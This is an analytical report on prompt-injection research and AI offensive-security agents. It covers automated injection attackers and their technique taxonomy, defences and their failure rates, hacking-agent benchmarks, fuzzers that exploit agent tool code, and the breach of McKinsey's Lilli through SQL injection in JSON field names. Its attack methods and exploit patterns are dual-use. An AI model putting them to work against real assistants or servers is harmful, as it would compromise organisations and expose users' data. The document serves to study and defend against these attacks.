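| What the attacker changes | Example | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text's force as an instruction | Claiming to override earlier instructions | 7 | 26 |
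| Its apparent source | Imitating a tool's error message | 5 | 14 |
| Its legibility | Encoding it or switching language | 8 | 29 |
| The reason to comply | Claiming authority or urgency | 7 | 32 |
| The situation | Presenting the request as fiction | 4 | 13 |
| The form of the response | Dictating how the answer must begin | 3 | 18 |

AutoPI usually begins with a fixed template from the benchmark. In the explore phase, it writes one short injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques in the taxonomy, working from a definition and usually an example. In the exploit phase, it writes up to three variants of each injection that failed, using the judge's diagnosis but keeping to the same sub-technique. The attacking model also sees the document that will surround its text, so it can match the style. Including the template, AutoPI makes at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts per scenario.

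In one AgentDojo scenario, a user asks an assistant to summarise an online article and send the summary to a colleague. The attacker controls some text on the article's page and wants the assistant to send the colleague a phishing link. The template failed, but an injection that imitated an error message succeeded on the seventh attempt.

A second version of AutoPI skips the taxonomy and rewrites the template over up to 600 attempts. Damianakis and Psounis compared both versions with three recent attackers. PIMiner builds a library of strategies from earlier attacks. Climbing the Hill uses reinforcement learning against increasingly resistant targets. AutoDojo uses a language model to repeatedly improve its injections, without prior training.

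The researchers used two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal in banking, workplace chat, travel and general office work, and a program checks whether the harm occurred. IPI Arena has 41 scenarios involving tool use, coding and operating a computer. Many of its scenarios are stricter because they also require the assistant to hide the attack from the user. The main target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The researchers used a sample of 97 AgentDojo scenarios for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, which costs money to query.

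| Attacker | Qwen, AgentDojo: ASR | Qwen, AgentDojo: techniques that worked | Haiku, AgentDojo: scenarios broken | Qwen, IPI Arena: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed template | 10.4% | 5 of 34 | 4 of 97 | 0 of 41 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 | 5 of 97 | 16 of 41 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 | 5 of 97 | 15 of 41 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2%, without general office work | 21 of 34 | 4 of 57 | not run |
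| AutoPI, taxonomy and variants | 42.9% | 31 of 34 | 6 of 97 | 14 of 41 |
| AutoPI, template rewrites | 68.2% | 20 of 34 | 6 of 97 | 11 of 41 |

For the AgentDojo success rates against Qwen, the researchers tried to give each attacker the same computing power, including any used for training. This allowed Climbing the Hill 41 attempts per scenario and PIMiner 32, while AutoPI got 529 because each of its attempts used less computing power. AutoDojo used about three times its share. PIMiner had a different advantage, because it had built its library by attacking Qwen on AgentDojo.

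According to the abstract, AutoPI's ASR against Haiku was 20% to 50% higher than that of the other adaptive attackers. These percentages correspond to differences of one or two scenarios, which are too small to rank the attackers. AutoPI broke six scenarios, while PIMiner and Climbing the Hill each broke five. On the 57 scenarios that AutoDojo could run, AutoPI broke six and AutoDojo broke four. The benchmark's own template had already broken four of AutoPI's six, so about 44,500 runs of the target yielded only two more.

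Success rates depended much more on the target model than on the attacker. Adaptive attackers succeeded in 43% to 84% of all AgentDojo scenarios against Qwen, but only 5% or 6% of the sampled scenarios against Haiku. Some of this difference may be due to settings, since Qwen ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Damianakis and Psounis did not attack stronger models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6, because hundreds of attempts per scenario would have exceeded their budget.

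### Success rates and technique coverage

An attacker can break many scenarios with the same trick. Over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes against Qwen included a claim of authority. Damianakis and Psounis therefore also report technique coverage, the share of known ways of building an injection that succeed at least once against a target. The version of AutoPI that sweeps the taxonomy of techniques broke half as many scenarios as Climbing the Hill but succeeded with 31 techniques, compared with Climbing the Hill's 21.

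The two measures can disagree even within one system. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google attacking agent that keeps a map of how outside text might travel through a target and lead to a harmful action. One part of the agent, the explorer, looks for untested routes, while another, the exploiter, repeats and varies the promising ones. The researchers counted each combination of a harm, an injection method and a place for the text as one vulnerability. When they ran each part alone, the exploiter succeeded in more of its tests (45.5%, against 40.0% for the explorer) but found only 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the explorer found 81. Together, the two parts succeeded in 52.4% of tests and found 96.

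These percentages are shares of individual tests, while AutoPI's are shares of scenarios, so they are not comparable. The ASPIRE agent also chooses which harms to attempt and writes the user's request, which gives it considerable freedom. For example, it might have the user ask the assistant to check the calendar and handle any follow-ups, which invites the assistant to act on whatever it reads there.

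Low coverage can also make a model look safer than it is. Let R_c(f) be the share of scenarios in which target f withstands the best attacker limited to class c of the taxonomy. An attacker needs only one class that works, so the figure that matters is the lowest R_c(f) over the full set of classes C. If a test includes only a subset S, then

min_{c∈S} R_c(f) ≥ min_{c∈C} R_c(f),

so leaving out a class can only improve the apparent result.

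Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. An adaptive attacker with 150 attempts broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios. When the testers restricted the attacker to turn injection, which disguises planted text as a new turn in the conversation, it succeeded in 64%. This suggests that a general search can try a technique without exploring it enough to find an attack that works.

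The range of attacks also matters when developers use them to train models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which Damianakis and Psounis cite, describes a model whose training was expanded with attacks that mostly followed two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, apparently because the model had learned to recognise the templates at the expense of more general resistance.

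AutoPI's lead in coverage should be treated with some caution because the taxonomy that guides its search is also used to score it. To reduce this problem, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label every successful injection from the text alone, without being told which attacker wrote it. They also compared equal numbers of successful injections from each attacker. With 98 each on AgentDojo, AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques and PIMiner 20.4, a much smaller gap than 31 to 22. With eight each on IPI Arena, PIMiner led by 16.9 to 8.8 because each of its injections combines about five techniques, while AutoPI's combine fewer than two. AutoPI's claim to broader coverage is therefore well supported on AgentDojo but not on IPI Arena.

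### Defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, is the retest mentioned earlier, in which most of the twelve defences failed more than 90% of the time. The original tests used fixed collections of injections, whereas Nasr and colleagues let the attacker reword them. According to Damianakis and Psounis, four of the defences against injection failed at least 95% of the time. These were Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it; prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text; Meta-SecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections; and MELON, which runs the task again with the user's request hidden and looks for actions that happen anyway.

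Later experiments with add-on defences agree with this result. He and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.7 Flash in AgentDojo's environments. Without a defence, 52.4% of their tests succeeded. Spotlighting reduced that to 45.9%, MELON to 51.0% and PI-Guard, a program that detects injections, to 42.0%. MELON had the smallest effect on the success rate but eliminated the largest number of distinct vulnerabilities, about 18 of 96. PI-Guard eliminated 12 and Spotlighting 7.

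Models have become harder to attack. Three other automated attackers tested alongside ASPIRE each succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests against Gemini 3.7 Flash, although the same methods had high success rates against the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. They could only reword an injection for a fixed user request and goal, whereas ASPIRE, which succeeded in 52.4% of tests, could look for a more favourable situation. The newer model resists most attempts to force a particular outcome, but an attacker with enough freedom to vary the situation can still find requests and documents that make an injection succeed.

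Defences that restrict the assistant's actions have also done well so far. Damianakis and Psounis replayed successful injections from 351 scenarios against three such systems. Of these injections, 7.7% worked again against Progent, 2.6% against DRIFT and 8.3% against ROPE. The systems also lowered the assistant's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. The researchers tried each injection only once, without changing it, so a persistent attacker would probably succeed more often. Rewording would help less against CaMeL, where no wording can add a step to the plan.

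Zhu and Yang report even lower attack success rates with a monitor that intervenes when an assistant's actions begin to resemble a known attack. It cut their own attacker's success rate to 0.0% without making the assistant less useful. But the monitor had learned from attacks found by that same attacker, so the result is weak evidence that it would stop attackers who use different methods.

### What persistence adds

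If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78 for 150 attempts. About 78% of attackers who try 150 times would then succeed against a model that resists 99% of injections.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. If attacks always succeeded in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the rest, the average success rate would still be 1%, but 150 attempts per scenario would break no more scenarios than one attempt would. With an average success rate of 1%, 150 attempts per scenario could therefore break anywhere from 1% to 78% of scenarios, depending on how much the success rate varies between them.

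Climbing the Hill shows this effect on AgentDojo. Its attack method writes all the injections for a scenario in advance, so it doesn't learn from failures. On Qwen, the first attempt broke 42.6% of the scenarios, and 100 attempts broke 87.4%. If every attempt in every scenario had a 42.6% chance of success, ten attempts would break 99.6%. The actual rate was lower because the scenarios that survived the early attempts were mostly the difficult ones.

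An adaptive attacker may do better than the formula predicts, since each failure helps it choose the next attempt. But outside the laboratory, a failure can also alert the company, which may block the sender or add a filter. If 150 firms use the same assistant with the same settings, an injection that works at one is also likely to work at many of the others.

### Laboratory rates and real attacks

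The success rates in these experiments are not estimates of how often real attacks work, because the automated attackers know or choose the user's request, see the result of each attempt and risk nothing by failing. The rates are not an upper limit either, because stronger attackers are possible. For example, AutoPI used a mid-sized model to write its injections and put one sub-technique in each, while the typical template in existing collections combines three techniques.

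AI companies report low attack success rates for their recent models. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in 2026. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct injection attempts. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 150 independent attempts succeeds is about 7%. In the copy of the public competition, which tests indirect injection, GPT-Red's average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%.

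GPT-5.6 did worse on harder tests. Wallace and colleagues held out some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks and several kinds of task from the model's training. In tests on these, its rate of resisting attacks ranged from just over 50% to 89%, although grading errors may account for some of the failures. A company whose assistant does unusual work may face conditions closer to these than to those that produced the 0.05% figure.

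In Google's tests, Gemini 4 Argon carried out hidden instructions in 0.7% of cases, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The Italian news site does not say how many attempts the attacker had. If 0.7% is the chance per attempt, at least one of 150 independent attempts would succeed about 65% of the time, but if the figure already allows for many attempts, the model is far more resistant. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi reviewed Google's 217-page safety report and called the model's resistance to injection world class, but complained that many of the report's scores were not explained well enough to interpret.

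These figures mostly describe the model alone, but commercial products add other protections. Wallace and colleagues say that their competition test overstates what real attackers could achieve because it omits such protections. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* lists several for Gemini's agent, including programs that scan emails and web pages before the model reads them and a requirement that users confirm high-impact actions. Google acknowledges that no detector catches every injection, and uses fixed rules outside the model to limit which web addresses the agent can open or send data to.

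## Experiments that measure agents as hackers

AutoPI and similar programs search for the wording of an injection. A hacker also has to work out what the target is, choose a method, run tools and notice when an attack has worked. Researchers often measure these skills with capture-the-flag challenges. Each challenge has a deliberately vulnerable system containing a secret string, the flag, and an agent proves that it got in by submitting it. A program can check the answer, so nobody has to judge thousands of runs by hand.

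### Agents against AI targets

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve language models on 70 challenges from Crucible, a site where people practise attacking AI systems. Dreadnode, the security company that employs the researchers, runs the site. Twenty of the challenges involve prompt injection, and others include fooling image classifiers and extracting a system prompt. Each model received the same description and starter code as a human player and could write and run Python to interact with the target, but it couldn't see the target's internal workings. A run ended when the model submitted the right flag or had taken 100 steps. All but one of the models attempted each challenge ten times.

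Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving 43 of the 70 challenges (61%) at least once, but it succeeded in only 46.9% of its runs. The first figure is more relevant to an attacker who can retry, and the second to one who gets a single chance. Success also varied with the type of challenge.

| Type of challenge | Challenges | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: successful runs | Gemini 2.5 Pro: successful runs | o3-mini: successful runs |
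|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 20 | 62.0% | 59.0% | 41.5% |
| Prompt injection with RAG | 5 | 60.0% | 46.0% | 38.0% |
| System exploitation | 5 | 26.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Extracting a system prompt | 3 | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The models were better at persuading another model than at system exploitation, although five challenges are too few to measure the difference precisely. Some low scores also reflect trouble with the harness, which required models to put code between a particular pair of tags to run it. Qwen 32B made syntax errors in 99.6% of its runs and solved two challenges, while o3-mini made them in 2.9% and solved 33. Weak models might have done better with a more forgiving harness.

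The models tested date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Later models are much better at programming and using tools, but the models inside today's products are harder to mislead than those in Crucible's challenges. The 61% from mid-2025 is therefore a poor guide to how well a current agent would do against a current assistant.

### Automated and manual attempts

Dreadnode had already studied how people did on the same site. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attack attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 Crucible challenges over 400 days. They report that automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. These rates count each user once per challenge, however many attempts they made. Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

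The gap does not show that automation caused the extra successes, because users chose whether to automate. Someone who writes an attack script probably knows more about security than the average visitor and is unlikely to give up early. The labelling of sessions adds to the problem. The researchers had no record of who used a script, so they labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual. They trained a classifier to help with the rest, and it relied most on the number of requests. A casual visitor who sent five messages and left therefore counts as a manual failure, and 41% of users never solved anything.

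Other biases work in the opposite direction. Mulla and colleagues point out that people have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes, so they tend to use scripts on the harder ones. Automation could therefore help more or less than the 22-point gap suggests. To measure its effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people of similar skill to work with or without it.

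"Automated" also did not necessarily mean that an AI agent was in charge. Many scripts just tried variations, and more than half of the 347 automated pairs also included manual sessions. The study does show that persistence can work. In one challenge, a chatbot could query a database but was instructed to keep one table secret. An automated session failed 613 times. On the 614th attempt, the chatbot refused the request but printed the secret table in the same reply. None of the models in AIRTBench solved this challenge.

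The human records also cast doubt on AIRTBench's claim that models were over 5,000 times faster than people on hard challenges. Mulla and colleagues measured the time from a user's first submission to the successful one, including breaks, so if a person returned to a puzzle and solved it a week later, the recorded time was a week. Averages calculated this way can reach hundreds of hours, yet successful users spent a median of 22 minutes. If Dawson and colleagues timed people the same way, much of the models' measured advantage comes from counting time when people weren't working on the challenges.

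Dreadnode has since built an agent that writes the scripts, described in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026). A person states a goal in ordinary language, such as testing whether a model will write malware. The agent picks from more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of rewriting a prompt, generates a Python script, runs it and sorts the results by severity. The person can then ask for a different method without repeating the goal. According to the paper's subtitle, this reduces the work "from weeks to hours".

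The figure of hours comes from one case study, in which the agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama 4 Scout in about three hours. The figure of weeks is an estimate, because nobody timed a person doing the same assessment by hand. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they used a limited set of attacks and that a full assessment takes days. They also did not compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. The system plausibly saves a programmer's time, but they did not measure how much.

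The paper reports a headline success rate of about 85%, but its table of outcomes lists 401 full successes out of 674 attacks, or 59.5%, and 253 refusals. The agent tried to talk the target model into producing harmful or biased text. The model had no company documents to leak and no tools to misuse.

### How a model's output reaches a database or shell

When an assistant has tools, the code behind them can be the weak point. Suppose the purchasing assistant turns an employee's question into an SQL command and the application runs whatever the model writes. A user can then ask for a command that deletes a table. A careful developer would not run a command that a stranger had typed into a web form, but could miss that the model's output also depends on what the user types, because it looks like part of the application. Parameterised queries don't help if the model writes the entire command.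 The same mistake can expose a shell, the program through which a server accepts commands, or a Python interpreter.

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in a popular open-source agent that had a tool for searching documents with a permission check. An attacker could ask for such a search in the chat and include a certain keyword followed by program code. The model correctly chose the tool and copied the attacker's text into the tool call. When the tool found the keyword, it ran the rest of the text as Python on the server. The flaw was in the code that trusted the model's output, and the developers have since fixed it.

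Liu and colleagues built a fuzzer called AgentFuzz to find such flaws automatically. A fuzzer runs software on many generated inputs and watches for misbehaviour. Ordinary fuzzers alter inputs a few bytes at a time, which rarely turns one meaningful request into another. AgentFuzz first reads the application's source code and lists the places where the application runs commands, queries a database or does something else dangerous. A language model then writes a plausible request based on the names of the functions that lead to these operations. AgentFuzz sends the request and records how close the application comes to the dangerous operation.

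If the model inside the application picks the wrong tool, AgentFuzz rewrites the request to suit the right one. If the right tool runs but rejects the input, AgentFuzz works out from the code what the input must contain, such as the keyword in the example, and adds it to the request. Once a request reaches the dangerous operation, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test command and checks that the command arrives intact.

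Liu and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on 20 widely used open-source agents with web interfaces. It found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of them, and 23 of the flaws (27 in one passage of the paper) received numbers in the CVE catalogue, the public register of software vulnerabilities. All 34 were real, whereas an earlier tool that analysed the code without running it found ten of the same flaws and raised 332 false alarms. AgentFuzz took about two hours to find each flaw, and its language model cost no more than $6.90 per application on average.

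A harmless test command might get through where a malicious one would not, so the researchers also tried real attacks. All 34 flaws were exploitable. In 14 cases, they had to add a simple prompt injection to get past the model's refusals, and in five they had to escape from a restricted environment for running code. Some developers had relied on the model for protection. Microsoft's TaskWeaver, for example, instructed its model to reject requests with potential security risks. Checks in the code worked better. The researchers reviewed 83 dangerous operations that AgentFuzz had not flagged. Users could influence four of them, but strict checks prevented attacks, for example by accepting only numbers. The researchers also found one real flaw that AgentFuzz had missed.

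Other researchers have found related flaws in similar software. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes a fuzzer that looks for requests that make an agent use up its computing resources. The fuzzer found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents. In *TaintP2X*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 75 open-source projects for unsafe paths from a prompt to a sensitive operation, and developers confirmed seven vulnerabilities. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) looks for flaws that appear only when an agent uses several tools in sequence.

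These flaws are better evidence about real products than a capture-the-flag score, because nobody planted them. But AgentFuzz needs the source code and a copy of the application that it can monitor from inside, and outsiders have neither for most commercial assistants. If a company uses open-source software, though, an attacker can study a private copy for as long as necessary and target the company only once an attack works.

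### Break-ins on 300 test servers

An outsider without the source code must first find out what software a server runs. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, tested 19 models under this condition. They chose 30 publicly known flaws from 2015 to 2025 that let an attacker run commands on a server. For each flaw, they built ten servers that combined the vulnerable program with one or three others that had no known flaws.

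The agent was given the server's address and told to take control of the server. It had standard tools for scanning the server and identifying its software, as well as Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks on known flaws. It succeeded if it obtained a working shell within about 40 minutes or 40 steps. Each model had three tries at each server and needed to succeed only once.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro broke into 69.3% of the servers with one secure program and 68.7% of those with three. Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-72B from 2024, broke into 12.0% and 10.7%. Adding secure programs made little difference, so the models could usually tell which program to attack. Models that scored higher on LiveBench, a test of general ability, tended to break into more servers. The correlation was 0.89 for servers with one secure program and 0.83 for those with three. Developers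 may therefore make models better at hacking just by improving their general ability.

The 300 servers contain only 30 different flaws, so the test covers a narrower range than its size suggests. The models also relied on Metasploit for much of the difficult work. Gemini 3 Pro exploited a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI agents, that became public in April 2025, three months after the model's training data ended. Luo and colleagues describe such flaws as unknown to the model. But Metasploit already contained the attack, so the model only had to recognise the software and select the matching attack. Companies that are slow to install updates are still at risk, because an old model can use a new attack as soon as somebody adds it to a public tool.

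### Why penetration-testing agents fail

Luo and colleagues attribute most of the stronger models' failures to inadequate or badly used tools rather than poor reasoning. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a different result in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, which examined 200 failed runs from five research systems. In 42% of them, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool or the knowledge to carry it out. It might recognise a SQL injection flaw but write a command that didn't run. In the other 58%, the agent had adequate tools but lost track of what to do next.

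Agents made several kinds of mistakes. Some found a password early but had forgotten it by the time they needed it. Some committed to one line of attack and missed an easier one, while others kept collecting information without using it. Others completed the separate steps of an attack but failed to connect them.

The length of the task explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. On web challenges that take one to three steps, Deng and colleagues found that better tools resolved 68% of failures. On a simulated company network of five computers, where an attack takes five to ten steps, 79% of failures persisted despite better tools. Luo and colleagues used the shorter kind of task, a single break-in on one server.

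Deng and colleagues trace the planning failures to one cause, that agents can't tell how hard a line of attack will be. Their own system, PentestGPT v2, calculates a difficulty score for each line of attack:

D = 0.3*H* + 0.3(1 − *E*) + 0.2*C* + 0.2(1 − *S*).

*H* is the estimated number of steps left, scaled from 0 to 1 relative to the other open lines of attack. *E* is the strength of the evidence that the attack will work, *C* is the share of the model's input limit already in use, and *S* is the share of earlier attempts that succeeded, adjusted for small samples. The researchers scale *H* because the model's estimates were off by about four steps on average, though it ranked lines of attack by length fairly well.

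The agent gathers more information if D is above 0.6 and attacks if D is below 0.3. Between those values, the model chooses which to do. For an agent trying to crack a password with *H* = 0.8, *E* = 0.3, *C* = 0.5 and *S* = 0.1, D is 0.73, so the agent should stop and gather more information. The original PentestGPT made 47 failed attempts to crack one password, while the new version gave up on the password and found a way around the login.

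The researchers also measured what each part of their system added, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| Agent | Web challenges solved | Single machines taken over, of 13 | Networked computers taken over, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent with a command line | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty scores and a search plan | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With memory outside the conversation | 85% | 12 | 4 |

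Planning and memory accounted for the whole gain of two computers on the test network, and better tools made no difference. This fits the diagnosis, but so small a gain on one network is limited evidence for it.

The plain agent solved 54%, while four older research systems with much more elaborate designs solved between 50% and 61% with the same model. Deng and colleagues conclude that many of those designs made up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, similarly find that the same harness performs substantially better with newer models, and ask researchers to test a plain agent with the same model before they credit a gain to their design. Deng and colleagues' claim that planning failures will outlast better models is less certain, because stronger models do seem to help with planning. The four older systems took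 over none of the five networked computers with GPT-4o but one or two with GPT-5.2.

PentestGPT v2 failed on one of the 13 machines because the machine used a custom communication protocol with no public documentation. After three failed attempts, the agent abandoned the only line of attack that could have worked. The agent's score can't distinguish a hopeless approach from an unfamiliar one, and companies' own software is often unfamiliar in this way.

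### Results for newer models

Agents built on 2026 models still fail at many harder tasks. *CyberPersistBench* (September 2026) tests whether an agent that is already inside a system can install software on it and keep access to it. With three attempts at each of 203 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 42.4% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro at 37.9%.

GPT-5.6 Sol also ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has safety rules against misuse. The rules blocked all three attempts at 22 of the 203 tasks, but the model completed 81 of the other 181.

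GPT-5.6 Sol's 42.4% can't be compared with the 69.3% of Luo and colleagues' servers that the Gemini model broke into, because the tasks are different. Changing benchmarks can also hide progress over time. He and colleagues' survey of penetration-testing systems calculates that the average of the best reported scores fell from 30% in 2023 to below 15% in 2025–2026. The 2023 figure comes from a single benchmark of short challenges, while later years include attacks on whole networks, where success rates are below 10%. When researchers hold the tasks constant, as Deng and colleagues did, newer models do better.

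### What carries over to live systems

Each server in Luo and colleagues' test had a flaw that the agent could exploit. An attacker who chooses a company has no such guarantee. The chance of a break-in is roughly

P(flaw within reach) × P(agent exploits it | flaw within reach),

and the test measures only the second factor. If one company in ten had a suitable flaw, an agent with a 69% success rate would get into about 7% of them. The test also doesn't show how an agent behaves when there is nothing to find, for instance whether it reports a break-in that didn't happen.

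Agents in these experiments can also tell when they have succeeded, because a flag has a set format and a program checks it immediately. The models in AIRTBench submitted 73,182 wrong flags, over 800 of them in a single run, with no penalty beyond the computing time. An intruder in a company's network has to decide which of thousands of files are valuable, with no program to confirm the choice.

The lack of defenders probably inflates the scores too. Automated sessions in Mulla and colleagues' data averaged 472 attempts, which a company could notice and block. Crucible limited how quickly agents could send requests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro hit that limit in 38% of its runs, but nobody investigated or locked it out. Deng and colleagues add that defenders can set traps, such as fake servers that appear vulnerable, and that their agent cannot tell these from real servers. Such defenses help only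 companies that have set them up and respond to the alarms.

Familiar targets can also inflate scores. Almost all of AIRTBench's challenges are public, and *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) warns that published solutions to its three test machines may be in the models' training data, so an agent that takes over such a machine may be remembering the solution. Deng and colleagues offer some evidence that memory is not the whole explanation. They entered PentestGPT v2 in a 2025 competition on the training site Hack The Box, where the 13 machines were new and their solutions were still secret, so the agent could not have memorised them. It gained control of ten machines, including all eight rated easy or medium, and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. The machines still had planted flaws and known goals.

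In other respects, the experiments may understate the danger. Most used models that are now a year or more old, and strict limits on time or steps ended many runs that a real attacker could have continued. Attacks are also cheap, with PentestGPT v2 costing a median of $0.18 to run on a web challenge and $28.50 on the five-computer network. At those prices, a criminal can afford to attack many companies even if most attempts fail.

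The results carry over best to known flaws in unpatched software, because a company's server can run the same vulnerable program as the test server, and the same public attack will work on both. They carry over less well to a custom-built assistant such as McKinsey's Lilli, whose flaws are not in any catalogue. An agent has to discover those flaws itself, though they may be of a familiar type, such as a missing login check or a SQL injection.

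## The breach of McKinsey's chatbot Lilli

In February 2026, an offensive agent found flaws of this type in Lilli, the assistant that the consultancy McKinsey built for its own staff. CodeWall, the startup that ran the agent, says the agent began with only a domain name and within two hours had read and write access to the production database, which contains real users' data. McKinsey confirmed a vulnerability and fixed it. Nearly all the technical detail comes from CodeWall, which sells automated security testing.

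McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023. According to CodeWall, more than 70% of the firm's roughly 43,000 employees use it, sending over 500,000 prompts a month on subjects including strategy, client projects and mergers. Lilli uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to answer from decades of McKinsey's own research.

### From the choice of target to the repair

CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that he had looked for a target by asking a model to find high-profile organisations that publish rules for reporting security flaws and meet a few other criteria. The model suggested McKinsey, citing its disclosure policy and recent updates to Lilli.

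The agent began by mapping the application. It found that anyone could read Lilli's developer documentation, which described more than 200 endpoints and the inputs they accept. Twenty-two of the endpoints did not require a login.

One of those 22 saved users' search queries to the database. Its code handled the text of each search safely but inserted the names of the request's fields directly into a SQL command. The agent noticed that the database's error messages repeated these names word for word, which suggested they had become part of the command. It made fifteen more attempts, learning a little about the command from each error, until the database returned real data. It then combined this flaw with broken object-level authorisation to read individual employees' search histories.

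| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The agent finds the SQL injection. CodeWall confirms the full attack and documents 27 findings. |
| 1 March | CodeWall emails a summary to McKinsey's security team. |
| 2 March | McKinsey's head of information security replies and asks for detailed evidence. McKinsey closes the open endpoints, blocks public access to the documentation and takes its development environment offline. |
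| 9 March | CodeWall publishes its report. |
| 11 March | McKinsey publishes a statement on its investigation. |

CodeWall does not explain how the attack involved the development environment, where programmers test code. Such environments often have weaker login rules than the finished product, so the agent may have entered through one that was connected to real data.

It is also unclear how long the endpoints had been open. In the Hacker News discussion of CodeWall's report, an anonymous commenter who claimed inside knowledge wrote that a year earlier staff could reach Lilli only through the company's private network and login system. Nobody has verified this, but if it is true, programmers may have written some endpoints assuming that outsiders would never reach them.

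### The flaw in the field names

Browsers often send requests in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. In a made-up application, a search might arrive as:

```
{"topic": "steel prices"}
```

Suppose the application stores the search with this code:

```
command = "INSERT INTO searches (" + field_name + ") VALUES (?)"
run(command, value)
```

The database receives the command `INSERT INTO searches (topic) VALUES (?)` and, separately, the value "steel prices". The question mark is a placeholder for that value. This is a parameterised query, so SQL typed in place of "steel prices" would do no harm.

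The field name has no such protection. If the sender changes "topic" to "banana", the command becomes `INSERT INTO searches (banana) VALUES (?)`, and the database returns an error because the table has no column called "banana". The error is harmless, but it shows that the sender can change the command itself. An attacker would replace "banana" with SQL. If the application passes the database's error messages back to the sender, the attacker can also see why each attempt failed and correct the next one.

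Programmers can't solve this by using a second placeholder for the name, because the database has to know which columns a command concerns before it can prepare to run it. D'Angelo's *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* cites OWASP's guidance that placeholders protect values but not table and column names. *CWE-89*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, traces SQL injection to SQL's lack of any real distinction between commands and data. Parameterised queries add that distinction only for values.

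The usual repair is a fixed list of permitted names:

```
permitted = {"topic", "region", "date"}
if field_name not in permitted:
    reject the request
```

The sender can now choose only among three names that the programmer wrote, so no outside text enters the command. MITRE describes this method, called allow-list validation, in its guidance for device makers.

A scanner that varies only values would miss this flaw. It would take the request above, replace "steel prices" with hundreds of prepared attack strings and leave "topic" unchanged. The database would store each string as text, and the replies would look normal. OWASP ZAP, a widely used free scanner, did not find the flaw when CodeWall ran it against Lilli. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed it for more than two years, though an outsider cannot easily know what a company's internal tests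 covered.

Other software has had similar flaws. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-42005* describes a SQL injection through JSON field names in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. Red Hat rated it only moderate, partly because an attacker must control the field names, which programmers usually set in advance. According to CodeWall, anyone on the internet could supply them to Lilli. Django (2025) later fixed another injection through names. Tools that read source code can catch this mistake. Veracode's *CWE 89 SQL Injection flaws* explains that its product may flag a query whose values are all safely bound because a variable supplies a table or column name. CodeWall's claim that standard tools would not flag the flaw is therefore too broad, although it is plausible for scanners that test an application from outside.

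### What the agent could reach and what it read

CodeWall lists large amounts of data in its report but rarely says what the agent did with them. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up*, Kiledjian (2026) objects that the report does not distinguish between three levels of exposure. Data are reachable if an intruder could have read them, accessed if the intruder did read them, and exfiltrated if the intruder copied them out.

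| Data | CodeWall's figure | Level that the published record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million | Reachable. CodeWall does not say how many the agent read. |
| Files | 728,000 | File names accessed, at least in part. Whether the contents were reachable is in dispute. |
| User accounts | 57,000 | Reachable. The agent accessed at least one employee's identifier. |
| System prompts and model configurations | 95, for 12 types of model | Accessed, at least in part, since CodeWall describes what they reveal. |
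| Employees' search histories | No figure | Accessed for some employees. |
| Passages in the document store | 3.68 million | Reachable, along with the locations of the stored files. |
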